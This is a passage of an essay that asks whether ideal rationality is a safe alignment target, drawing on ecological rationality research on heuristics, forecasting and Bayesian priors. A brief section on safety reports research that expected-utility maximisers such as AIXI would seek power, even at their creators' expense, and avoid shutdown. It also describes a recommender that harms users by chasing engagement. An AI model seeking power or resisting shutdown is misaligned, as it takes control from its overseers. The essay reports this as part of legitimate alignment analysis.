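# Is ideal rationality a safe target for AI alignment? The challenge from ecological rationality

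## What it means to aim AI at ideal rationality

AI alignment is the technical project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how much of the field has borrowed its target, the ideally rational agent, from economics and decision theory. This agent has consistent preferences, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the option with the highest expected utility, however much computation this takes. Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People do badly by this standard because they contradict themselves, misjudge probabilities and decide by rules of thumb. Research on ecological rationality, which judges a decision rule by how well it serves its user in a given environment,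 casts doubt on a natural conclusion from this, that machines should do better and should help people to do better too.

An assistant that calculates and a person who follows a rule can make different choices in the same situation. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, want to divide a heater, a pump and a tent. Ana values them at 45, 20 and 35 points, and Ben at 35, 40 and 25. These numbers come from an example in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025). An assistant that maximises total value gives each item to whoever values it more. A person whose rule is that everyone gets the same value gives Ana the tent and Ben the heater, worth 35 points to each, and gives the pump to nobody.

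| Division | Ana | Ben | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater and tent to Ana, pump to Ben | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Heater to Ana, pump and tent to Ben | 45 | 65 | 110 | 20 |
| Tent to Ana, heater to Ben, pump to nobody | 35 | 35 | 70 | 0 |

People choose even splits like this one, which looks like a mistake because both neighbours would do better under the division in the middle row. Hosseini and Khanna gave four language models ten division problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe had given to human subjects in 2007, running each problem 100 times per model. In one problem, only one division was perfectly equal, and a different division would have left somebody better off and nobody worse off. The equal division was still the most common choice among people, 32.6% of whom proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

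These 2024 models tended to hand out the goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly. But when the same problem came with a list of solutions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. Careful optimisation does not explain these answers, because an ideally rational agent would rank all the outcomes once, overlooking none, and would not switch when given a list.

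### The axioms and the formula

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account of an ideally rational agent. It sets four conditions on the agent's preferences among lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with known probabilities.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
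- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is. The same goes for any other fixed odds.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it had attached a number u, the utility, to every outcome and ranked each lottery L by the sum

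EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the outcomes and the p's their probabilities. The choice of zero and of unit is free: as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem, replacing u by au + b, with a above zero, changes nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a lottery with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If an agent's utility equals the money it gains or loses, the expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, so the agent takes the bet. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to zero. Another agent might dread the loss and give it a utility of −25, while valuing the win at 20. Its expected utility for the even bet is −2.5, so it declines. Both agents are ideally rational. The theorem derives utilities from an agent's preferences, so it cannot determine what the agent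 should prefer.

Completeness is the condition philosophers most readily give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many think rationality constrains the judgements a person holds but does not require a judgement on every pair of options. Most decision theorists require only that a person could complete a partial ranking without breaking the other requirements.

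The formula also needs probabilities. The ideal agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data, and updates it using Bayes's rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Nobody can do all of this. Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback, because exact updating takes a great deal of computation and there are exponentially many possible courses of events. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's estimate for a much simpler task, checking a set of beliefs for consistency. With as few as 140 logically independent beliefs, a full check covers about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations and would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion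 years. Defenders of the ideal reply that physicists also begin with frictionless planes, and that a standard can be worth approaching even if no one reaches it. Critics usually answer that physicists later add the friction back, while many philosophers treat their account of the ideal agent as final.

A standard for correct choices is also different from advice on how to make them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum, but they are not a guide to teaching children to add. So someone who accepts the four axioms as the definition of perfect choice still needs a separate argument for designing a system around them.

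### Three uses of the ideal

Alignment researchers build on them in three ways, and an objection that defeats one can leave the others standing.

The most direct way to aim AI at ideal rationality is to use the ideal as a design for the machine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this view, which they describe as the thesis that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility and that engineers should design and analyse AI systems accordingly. Some writers arrive at the view by predicting how advanced AI will behave. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that self-improving systems would represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out the related argument that AI with broad, high-level cognitive abilities will behave as if it maximised expected utility. If these predictions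 are right, alignment has to work for agents of this kind, whether or not anyone would have chosen to build them.

Some evidence suggests that language models are moving in that direction. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four axioms and found that those which reason at length before answering comply more often than those which answer at once. With reasoning switched on, one small model, Qwen3-4B, began to accept gambles at almost exactly the point where their average payoff exceeded the sure sum. But when offered bets with the same expected value, it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, a preference that people share and that expected utility theory does not accommodate.

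The ideal is also used to interpret people's choices. A system meant to serve someone has to find out what that person values, and choices provide plenty of evidence. But inferring values from choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The common assumption is that they pick roughly what is best by their own standards, with random errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Because this assumption describes how people actually behave, experiments on people can refute it in a way that they cannot refute a design standard for machines.

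Lastly, the ideal can help decide which human preferences count. People who scroll through videos until two in the morning often wish they had not. In the workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose aligning AI to people's aspirations instead of their flaws, partly because present bias, the pull of immediate rewards, makes what people choose differ from what they endorse on reflection. Their own target is a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. In the purer form of the idea, the AI serves idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if fully informed, consistent and free of reasoning errors.

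A developer can adopt any of these without the others. For example, a booking tool might infer a traveller's tastes by assuming that she chooses more or less rationally, but itself only run one search and stop.

### The argument under test

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose research with Amos Tversky documented many of the ways in which people fall short of ideal rationality, came close to endorsing this aim in full. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) held that the main trouble with people is noise, meaning that they respond differently when shown the same thing twice. A program that observed a person's choices would choose better for that person because it would be free of noise. His evidence was that a simple equation fitted to a clinician's predictions forecasts outcomes better than the clinician does. Kahneman's advice was to "replace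 humans by algorithms whenever possible", and he expected a robot that had learned enough to be wiser than people, who frame their decisions too narrowly.

Spelled out and made general, the argument runs:

1. An agent that comes closer to ideal rationality achieves its goals better.
2. This remains true in social settings, where results depend on what others do.
3. Where people depart from the norm of ideal rationality, they are making errors.
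4. So a safe AI should meet the norm itself and correct for people's errors.

Premise 1 supports the ideal as a design for the machine. The simple argument for it is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for one trade after another and end up with what it started with, but poorer. This argument doesn't show whether being close to the ideal also benefits an agent that does not know all the outcomes or their probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes both as given.

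Premise 2 extends the same design to machines that deal with people and with one another. Ana and Ben will remember how the assistant treated them. If Ben resents getting 40 points to Ana's 80 and stops lending out his tools, the division with the highest total may turn out worse overall. A thorough enough calculation would include the resentment, and the premise relies on calculations being that thorough in practice.

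Premise 3 supports both the reading of choices and the filtering of preferences. If departures from the norm are errors, a system can average them out when it estimates what someone values and disregard them when it acts on that person's behalf. But some irregularities are not errors. If someone serves a different neighbour first each week because the neighbours are taking turns, the choices will look noisy to a system that records only who came first. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) raises the more general worry that rational choice theory covers what people should do to maximise utility but not what they care about.

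The same difficulty affects comparisons between people and machines. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions that 150 people had answered about whether their share of a pirates' treasure was acceptable or they would rather swap. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, matched the corresponding person's answer 61% of the time, while Phi-4-14B, a much smaller model, matched it 67% of the time. Across the study, stronger reasoning did not reliably bring models' answers closer to people's. The axioms don't determine which shares are fair, so we can't use them to attribute these disagreements to human error.

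The conclusion combines the uses, and it also doesn't follow from the premises alone. The premises are about success and mistakes in pursuing goals, while the conclusion is about safety.

### Selfishness and intelligence

An ideally rational agent need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the later axioms back to "economic man", whom John Stuart Mill described in 1844 as out for his own advantage, but the axioms constrain only the structure of preferences. The vocabulary is still misleading. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, notes that preferences are commonly called "rational" when they are merely complete and transitive, and that the term can carry further connotations.

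The assistant dividing goods between Ana and Ben shows how much the axioms leave open. If it subtracts one point from the total for every point of gap between the neighbours, the best division is the one in the middle row of the table, which scores 110 − 20 = 90. If the penalty is above three points, the even split beats every alternative, and the calculating assistant does what the rule-following neighbour did without breaking any axiom. More generally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe expected utility theory as an account of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to satisfy preferences, and not of value rationality, which concerns which preferences to have.

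Actual models can still be self-interested, even though the axioms do not require it. Han and colleagues found that, in the swap questions, people sometimes accepted an exchange that helped someone else at their own expense, while the models almost never did.

Intelligence, the ability to predict, plan and solve problems, is also distinct from ideal rationality. A trivial program that ranks three options in a fixed order has complete and transitive preferences over them. GPT-4o was far more capable, yet it reversed its choice when the equal division appeared on a menu. High intelligence is also compatible with almost any final goal. And the description "utility maximiser" is so broad that, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it fits even an "agent" that does nothing. We can therefore predict little about what an ideally rational system will do unless we also know its goals and beliefs.

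### What "safe" requires

Those goals and beliefs will contain mistakes. For this argument, a system is safe if its results stay acceptable even when its goals or beliefs are partly wrong.

An AI can be given a harmful goal without anyone intending harm. Levine gives the example of a content recommender meant to benefit its users, whose developers leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time spent on the platform. Material that makes users angry or addicted then scores well, and a better optimiser finds more of it. Premise 1 may be true of such a system, but that would make the harm worse.

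An extreme case of ideal rationality is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises its expected lifetime reward over an extremely wide range of possible worlds. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results showing that, for a wide range of utility functions, maximising expected utility also leads less extreme agents to seek power over their environment and avoid shutdown.

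An AI with a harmless goal can still do damage if its beliefs are false. Levine imagines a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, which is the correct choice given its map.

A defender of the ideal can answer that a properly rational drone would allow for errors in its map. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, a pizza dropped in traffic −1,000, and staying on the ground 0. A drone that assigns a 1% chance to its map being wrong computes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01 and stays on the ground. A drone that assigns no chance of error computes 1 and takes off. Both maximise expected utility flawlessly, and they act differently only because someone put the possibility of a map error into the first drone's prior.

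## Heuristics that fit their environments

A designer can include a map error in the drone's prior only if they have thought of it. The statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended expected utility theory to agents that supply their own probabilities, confined his theory to what he called small worlds. As researchers now use the term, a small world is a decision problem whose options, outcomes and probabilities the agent knows, such as a bet at roulette. In a large world, the agent does not know some of these. Savage thought that nobody could use his theory to plan a picnic or play a game of chess.

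These two examples are hard for different reasons. Chess has fixed rules, so every position has a best move, but finding it can take more computation than any player or machine has. A faster computer helps with that, but it does not help someone planning a picnic who has never thought of wasps. The premise that an agent does better the closer it comes to ideal rationality therefore needs testing in large worlds, where a lack of computation may not be the problem.

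Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, had a similar worry. In 1955 he proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms could manage with the information and computing power they have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His best-known example is satisficing. A house-hunter who satisfices decides what would be good enough, views houses one at a time and buys the first that qualifies.

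Simon added in 1956 that environments often have regularities that allow simple methods to work. He later compared the mind's abilities and the structure of its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complain that most theorists ignored the environment and took Simon to be saying only that people's mental abilities are limited.

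Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues built the study of ecological rationality around the structure of the environment, which earlier research had neglected. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe the method. Researchers write each heuristic as a program exact enough to run, work out which environments suit it, test it on real data and check whether people use it.

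Şimşek and Buckmann give an example in *Learning From Small Samples*. In January 2009 an airliner lost both engines just after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and the crew had to decide whether they could glide back. The answer depended on the plane's weight, speed and altitude and on the wind. The pilots ignored these and watched whether the airport stayed still in the windshield. If it rises, the plane will fall short of it. They landed on the Hudson River, and in later simulations the plane crashed before reaching the airport.

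Kahneman and Tversky studied heuristics mainly as sources of bias, meaning gaps between people's judgements and norms of logic or probability. For example, they asked people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but two thirds of the participants chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and words are easier to recall by their first letter. Gigerenzer and Brighton object in *Homo Heuristicus* that most consonants are more common in first place, so the five letters were an unusual sample. A judgement that is right for most consonants will look like a defect if the experimenter picks only the exceptions. Kahneman and Tversky repeatedly said that heuristics often serve people well, but they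 measured heuristics against a norm, while Gigerenzer and Todd measure them by their success in a given environment.

The two programmes also explain the use of heuristics differently. The traditional explanation is that thinking takes time and effort, so people give up some accuracy to save both. Gigerenzer and Brighton make a stronger claim, that more information or computation can lower accuracy even when it takes no extra time or effort, which they call a less-is-more effect. If the traditional explanation were complete, a machine with plenty of computing power would have little need for heuristics.

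### Take-the-best and tallying by hand

Much of the evidence comes from one kind of question: which of two objects scores higher on something the judge cannot observe? The judge might have to say which of two towns is larger, knowing only a few facts about each, called cues. The most studied heuristic for this task, take-the-best, has three rules:

- Search: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
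- Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
- Decision: choose the object that this cue favours.

If the objects do not differ on any cue, the judge guesses. A cue's validity v is how often it gives the right answer when it gives one at all:

v = (number of correct inferences using the cue) ÷ (number of possible inferences using the cue).

In tallying, the judge counts the cues in favour of each object and picks the object with more. This requires no ranking of the cues, but the judge has to look up every one.

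The table below adapts an artificial environment from *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015), replacing the abstract objects and cues with towns and facts. The largest town has size 8.

| Town | Airport | University | Football club | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | 1 |
| B | no | no | yes | 2 |
| C | no | yes | no | 3 |
| D | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| E | yes | no | no | 5 |
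| F | yes | no | yes | 6 |
| G | yes | yes | no | 7 |
| H | yes | yes | yes | 8 |

Four towns have an airport and four do not, so the airport cue gives an answer for 16 pairs. It is right for all of them, so its validity is 1. The university cue is right in 12 of its 16 pairs (0.75) and the football cue in 10 of 16 (0.63). Take-the-best therefore checks airports first, then universities, then football clubs.

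Town E has an airport and town D does not, so a judge comparing them with take-the-best stops at that cue and correctly picks E. A judge using tallying counts two cues for D and one for E, and wrongly picks D. Over all 28 pairs of towns, take-the-best is always right. Tallying is right in 21 pairs, wrong in one, and leaves the judge to guess in six.

Take-the-best does so well because of how the table sets each town's size, which is 1, plus 4 for an airport, 2 for a university and 1 for a football club. An airport adds more than the other two features together, so they can't overturn a choice based on it. Environments with this property are called noncompensatory. If D and E swapped sizes, tallying would get that pair right and take-the-best would get it wrong.

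Real cues vary in validity and in how often they apply. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues to compare the populations of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Having a team in the top football league had a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital had a validity of 1, but only 2% of pairs include the capital, so this cue was rarely useful.

Critics have pointed out that someone has to rank the cues beforehand. For the German cities, that could mean checking nine cues on 3,403 pairs, or 30,627 comparisons. Şimşek and Buckmann reply that a few comparisons are usually enough. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time, but the judge does not know whether the feature indicates a larger or a smaller town. After one example, the judge has an 80% chance of having the direction right, and so a 68% chance of answering the next question correctly (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After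 three examples, that chance rises to about 74%, and it cannot exceed 80%.

A heuristic that uses fewer cues is not always faster. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) found that people were slower with take-the-best than with tallying, and did worse with it under time pressure, because focusing on the right cue takes attention. The result reversed when a different layout made the cues easier to search.

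### The 20-dataset comparison

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these heuristics with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining cues. Regression weights the cues so that their combined prediction fits the known cases as closely as possible. It uses all the cues and accounts for how they overlap, so it comes closer than either heuristic to the ideal of weighing all the evidence.

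The researchers used 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They tested the methods by cross-validation, which means fitting a method to one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Earlier studies had found that equal weights could match regression, but had cross-validated only the regression. Todd and Gigerenzer report these averages:

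| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Of the three methods, regression fit known data best but predicted new data worst. Its accuracy fell nine percentage points between the two tests, while each heuristic's fell four. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, the theorists consistently expected take-the-best to come out five to ten points behind regression, and none guessed that it would win.

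There are stronger benchmarks than regression. Brighton and Gigerenzer later compared take-the-best on the German cities with five standard machine-learning methods: logistic regression, a decision-tree method, a simple neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. For each sample size, they split the cities at random into training and test sets 5,000 times. Take-the-best made the most accurate predictions at nearly every size.

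That result comes from one dataset, and a broader test was less favourable to simple heuristics. Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 datasets and trained each method on half of the objects. Logistic regression was right 74.7% of the time, decision trees 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3%, a single cue 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. Tallying was clearly the best method when there were very few training examples. Simple heuristics therefore seem to come very close to standard methods across many problems, and to beat them when there is little to learn from.

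This evidence counts against the assumption that using more information always gives better answers. It does not show that an ideally rational agent would lose to these heuristics, because none of the competitors was ideally rational. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) even proves that both heuristics are limiting cases of Bayesian inference.

### Why ignoring information can help

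Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

A method that learns separately from many samples of the same environment can make a different prediction each time. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much the predictions differ across samples. Noise is the randomness in the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

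Suppose that bus A takes two minutes longer than bus B on average, and that the daily difference has a standard deviation of six minutes. One commuter assumes that the buses are equally fast. Her estimate of the average difference is always zero, so it has a bias of two minutes and no variance, and its expected squared error is 4. Another commuter times both buses for several days and averages the differences. His estimate has no bias, but its variance is 36 divided by the number of days. His expected squared error is 9 after four days. The two errors are equal after nine days, and his falls to 1 after 36 days.

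Her assumption is false, but it gives the better estimate for the first eight days. Flexible methods face the same problem he does. Brighton and Gigerenzer fitted curves to London temperatures on 50 random days in 2000, and repeated this with 5,000 samples. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but curves of low to moderate flexibility were the most accurate on the other days. The very flexible curves had also fitted chance variation in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

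However, the formula applies to squared errors, while the dataset studies scored answers as right or wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, bias and variance do not simply add up under that kind of scoring. A rule that gives better estimates can therefore still lead to worse choices. If the commuters only want to know which bus is faster, and the daily differences follow a bell curve, four days of timing will identify the faster one about 75% of the time, while the commuter who assumes the buses are equal can only toss a coin.

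More direct evidence about take-the-best comes from a variant that does more calculation. Ordinary take-the-best ranks cues by their validity over all pairs. The "greedy" variant recalculates validity after each cue, using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided, so it allows for overlap between cues. Both produce the same kind of ranked list, and the greedy one provably fits known data at least as well. But its later rankings are based on fewer pairs, so they vary more from sample to sample. In 35 of Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 datasets, the ordinary ranking predicted better at some or all sample sizes and worse at none. The greedy ranking had that advantage in four. There was no difference in 22, and in the remaining two the greedy ranking predicted worse at small sample sizes but better at large ones.

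A good fit between a rule and its environment does not guarantee that the rule will do best. Take-the-best makes no mistakes on the eight towns once it has the right ranking. But when Brighton and Gigerenzer made take-the-best and the greedy version learn the ranking from small samples, in a larger environment of the same type, take-the-best did worse because its variance was higher, even though it had no bias there.

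Simplicity is also only one way to reduce variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer acknowledge that averaging the forecasts of many models reduces it too, although this adds complexity. A developer who fully accepts this explanation could therefore build a larger system instead of a simpler one.

### Three cases outside the laboratory

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide money among investments to get the best expected return for a given level of risk. When investing for his own retirement, he split his money equally. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested that rule, known as 1/N, against 14 optimising models on seven investment problems. Each model used ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month. The researchers then moved the window forward a month and repeated the test until the data ran out.

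No optimising model consistently beat equal division. Brighton and Gigerenzer report that it ranked first among the 15 strategies on certainty-equivalent return, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky one. It ranked second on turnover, the amount of trading required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

This happens because the optimiser has to estimate so many quantities. For 25 assets, Markowitz's method needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, and ten years of monthly data provide only 120 observations of each asset. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic version of the method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division among 25 assets.

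Defenders of optimisation blame its poor results on the input data. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) argued that ten years or less is too short a period for estimating expected returns. With longer histories, or even with rough but plausible assumptions, their optimised portfolios usually beat equal division on new data. Jagannathan and Ma showed in 2003 that optimisers can also do better under constraints known to be wrong, because the constraints reduce variance by more than they add bias. These replies are a convincing defence of optimisation with good inputs, but they also imply that optimising on recent data alone can be worse than not optimising.

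The second case is flu forecasting. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. According to *Why we need biased AI* (2022), it used 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) compared it with a recency heuristic that uses one number, predicting that this week's share will equal the most recent one observed. Over the years they studied, the heuristic's average error was about half that of Google's system.

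The searches had predicted flu well in the data Google's engineers started with, but people's reasons for searching changed. The system missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009. After Google revised it, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, as Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014. The recency heuristic doesn't depend on why people search, and each new count corrects the last mistake. But it needs someone to keep counting doctor visits, and it always detects turning points late. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the delayed official counts worked better than using either alone.

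Shops face a similar problem when they try to predict which customers will come back. Experienced managers often assume that anyone who has bought nothing for about nine months won't return. Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) compared such rules with a statistical model of purchasing and dropout, using 40 weeks of data to predict the next 40. The managers' rules were right for 83% of a clothing retailer's customers, against 75% for the model. For an airline the figures were 77% and 74%, and for a music seller both were 77%. *Why we need biased AI* also cites a later study of 60 datasets in which a rule of this type was more accurate than logistic regression and random forests, which average many decision trees.

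### When heuristics win and when they lose

Brighton and Gigerenzer note that any two forecasting methods are equally accurate when averaged over every logically possible environment. So a heuristic's success always depends on some fact about the environment in which it is used. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, list the features that matter most, including how predictable the outcome is, how much data is available, how much the cues overlap and how much they differ in importance. They add that simple rules can do well even against other strategic players, whose behaviour is especially hard to predict.

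Early research found that tallying did well when the cues together explained no more than about half of the variation in the outcome, when there were at most about ten objects per cue, and when the cues were correlated. Take-the-best also benefits from correlated cues, because the ones it skips mostly repeat information it has already used. Noisy outcomes and small samples favor both heuristics over more flexible models, because they increase those models' variance.

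Heuristics lose their advantage as data accumulate. If one bus is two minutes faster than another, a commuter who assumes they are equally fast will always be off by two minutes, while one who keeps timing them will get closer to the true difference. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) shows the same pattern in a dataset on car mileage, the largest of its four, where logistic regression was the most accurate method at every training size except the smallest.

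This matters for AI design because one system can be in both situations. A language model learns general facts from an enormous body of text, and there is little reason to expect it to gain from ignoring most of that evidence. But a booking tool with a record of only four hotel choices by a traveller has very little data about her. It may serve her better by assuming she wants what most travellers want than by fitting a detailed model to those four choices.

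Large samples are only useful if the future resembles the past. In a stable world, such as a casino or an unchanging factory process, old observations remain relevant, and careful estimation will eventually outperform simpler rules. In a changing world, much of the data may describe conditions that no longer hold. That favours rules with little to estimate, and rules like the recency heuristic that quickly discard old data. Todd and Gigerenzer also argue that the most important cues tend to stay important, so a rule that relies on them can keep working through a good deal of change.

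But sometimes the cue that changes is the most important one. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data from reunified Germany, the national capital was always the larger city in any pair, because the capital was Berlin. A few years earlier, the capital of West Germany had been Bonn, with about 300,000 people. If take-the-best had been applied to the West Germany of the 1980s with the later ranking of cues, it would have judged Bonn to be larger than Hamburg, a city of more than 1.5 million, because it would have stopped at the first cue before any other could correct the mistake.

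## Two defences of the ideal: better priors and consistent choice

A method that gave the capital cue a large but limited weight could have avoided the mistake about Bonn, because the other eight cues together could have outweighed it. Many defenders of ideal rationality think that, in general, simple rules win only against methods that use their information badly, and that the remedy is to use it better. Other defenders argue from consistency rather than accuracy. They say that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, so a capable agent has a reason to become consistent.

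### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues make the first argument mathematically. They start from ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. They code each comparison between two objects as a row of numbers, one per cue: 1 if the cue favours the first object, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. The outcome y is 1 or −1, depending on which object really scores higher. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

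‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²,

where X is the table of cue values. The first term is the squared error on the known comparisons. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty θ. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, it pulls the weights towards zero, and the data have less and less influence on them.

This penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior. Suppose that, before seeing any data, an agent's belief about each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance η². The matching penalty is θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. A more confident prior has a smaller η² and therefore a larger penalty.

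To derive tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the agent knows which way each cue points. For example, a football team's higher place in the league may help to predict a win or may be useless, but it does not predict a defeat. The prior for each weight is then half a bell curve, with no probability below zero. As this prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become more alike. Only their relative size affects which object the agent chooses, so in the limit the agent just counts the cues that favour each object.

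A small example shows the weights converging. Suppose an agent has tried two uncorrelated cues on the same ten comparisons, and one was right nine times and the other six times. With σ² set to 1, the agent's average estimates of the two weights are:

| Penalty θ | Better cue | Weaker cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 1.1 |

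With a penalty of 1,000, the agent treats the cues almost equally, because ten comparisons are weak evidence compared with such a strong prior. With an infinite penalty, no amount of evidence would change how it treats them.

Take-the-best needs a different prior, because it distinguishes good cues from poor ones but ignores the overlap between them. In Parpart and colleagues' second model, each cue makes its own prediction of the outcome, which the other cues can adjust, and the prior penalises only these adjustments. As the penalty grows towards infinity, each cue comes to predict alone, with a weight that depends on its validity. The model then follows the strongest prediction, which comes from the most valid cue on which the two objects differ. Take-the-best would use the same cue. This result also depends on the decision rule, because the same prior leads to tallying if the model counts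 the predictions instead.

Parpart and colleagues then ran models from the whole range, from regression to the heuristics, on the 20 datasets in which heuristics had beaten regression. They trained the tallying family on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data. A prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions in every dataset and at every sample size. Tallying usually predicted worse than even the regression end of the range, because the researchers had given the models the direction of each cue. When the models had to learn the directions, less-is-more effects reappeared, but intermediate priors still did best.

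Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. They argue that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match many real environments, and that a softer version of the same assumptions would succeed more often.

This explains well why heuristics work, but it is less useful as advice. The researchers compared many prior strengths on the test questions and saw which did best, whereas an agent has to choose one before it knows the answers. It can estimate a good strength from its training data, as statisticians routinely do, but with only ten comparisons, that means estimating one more thing from very little evidence.

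More information is mathematically guaranteed to help a Bayesian agent, on average, only if the agent's prior and its model of the data are correct. In a large world, they may not be. A stronger penalty on the 45 variables in Google Flu Trends would have made its predictions more cautious, but it would not have accounted for the possibility that people might start searching for flu for new reasons. For that, Google's engineers would have needed a prior over the ways people's searches could change.

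An extreme prior can also sacrifice little accuracy. In *Ecological rationality and economics*, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) list three conditions, any one of which is enough to make a rule that decides on the first differing cue no more biased than a weighted sum of all the cues. The first is the noncompensatory pattern of the eight towns, in which later cues can never overturn an earlier one. The second is that one object beats the other on every cue. The third is that one object never falls behind as the judge adds up the cues in order of importance. Şimşek (2013) found that these conditions are very common in 51 real datasets, and that in the median dataset such a rule did as well as regression in about 90% of cases. Where these conditions hold, a more refined prior can improve little on the simple rule.

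### Intractability on both sides

An agent with the right prior still has to compute with it. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively with its size. One example is Cherniak's problem of checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. The usual evidence that a problem is intractable is a proof that it is NP-hard. No fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP, which very few computer scientists believe.

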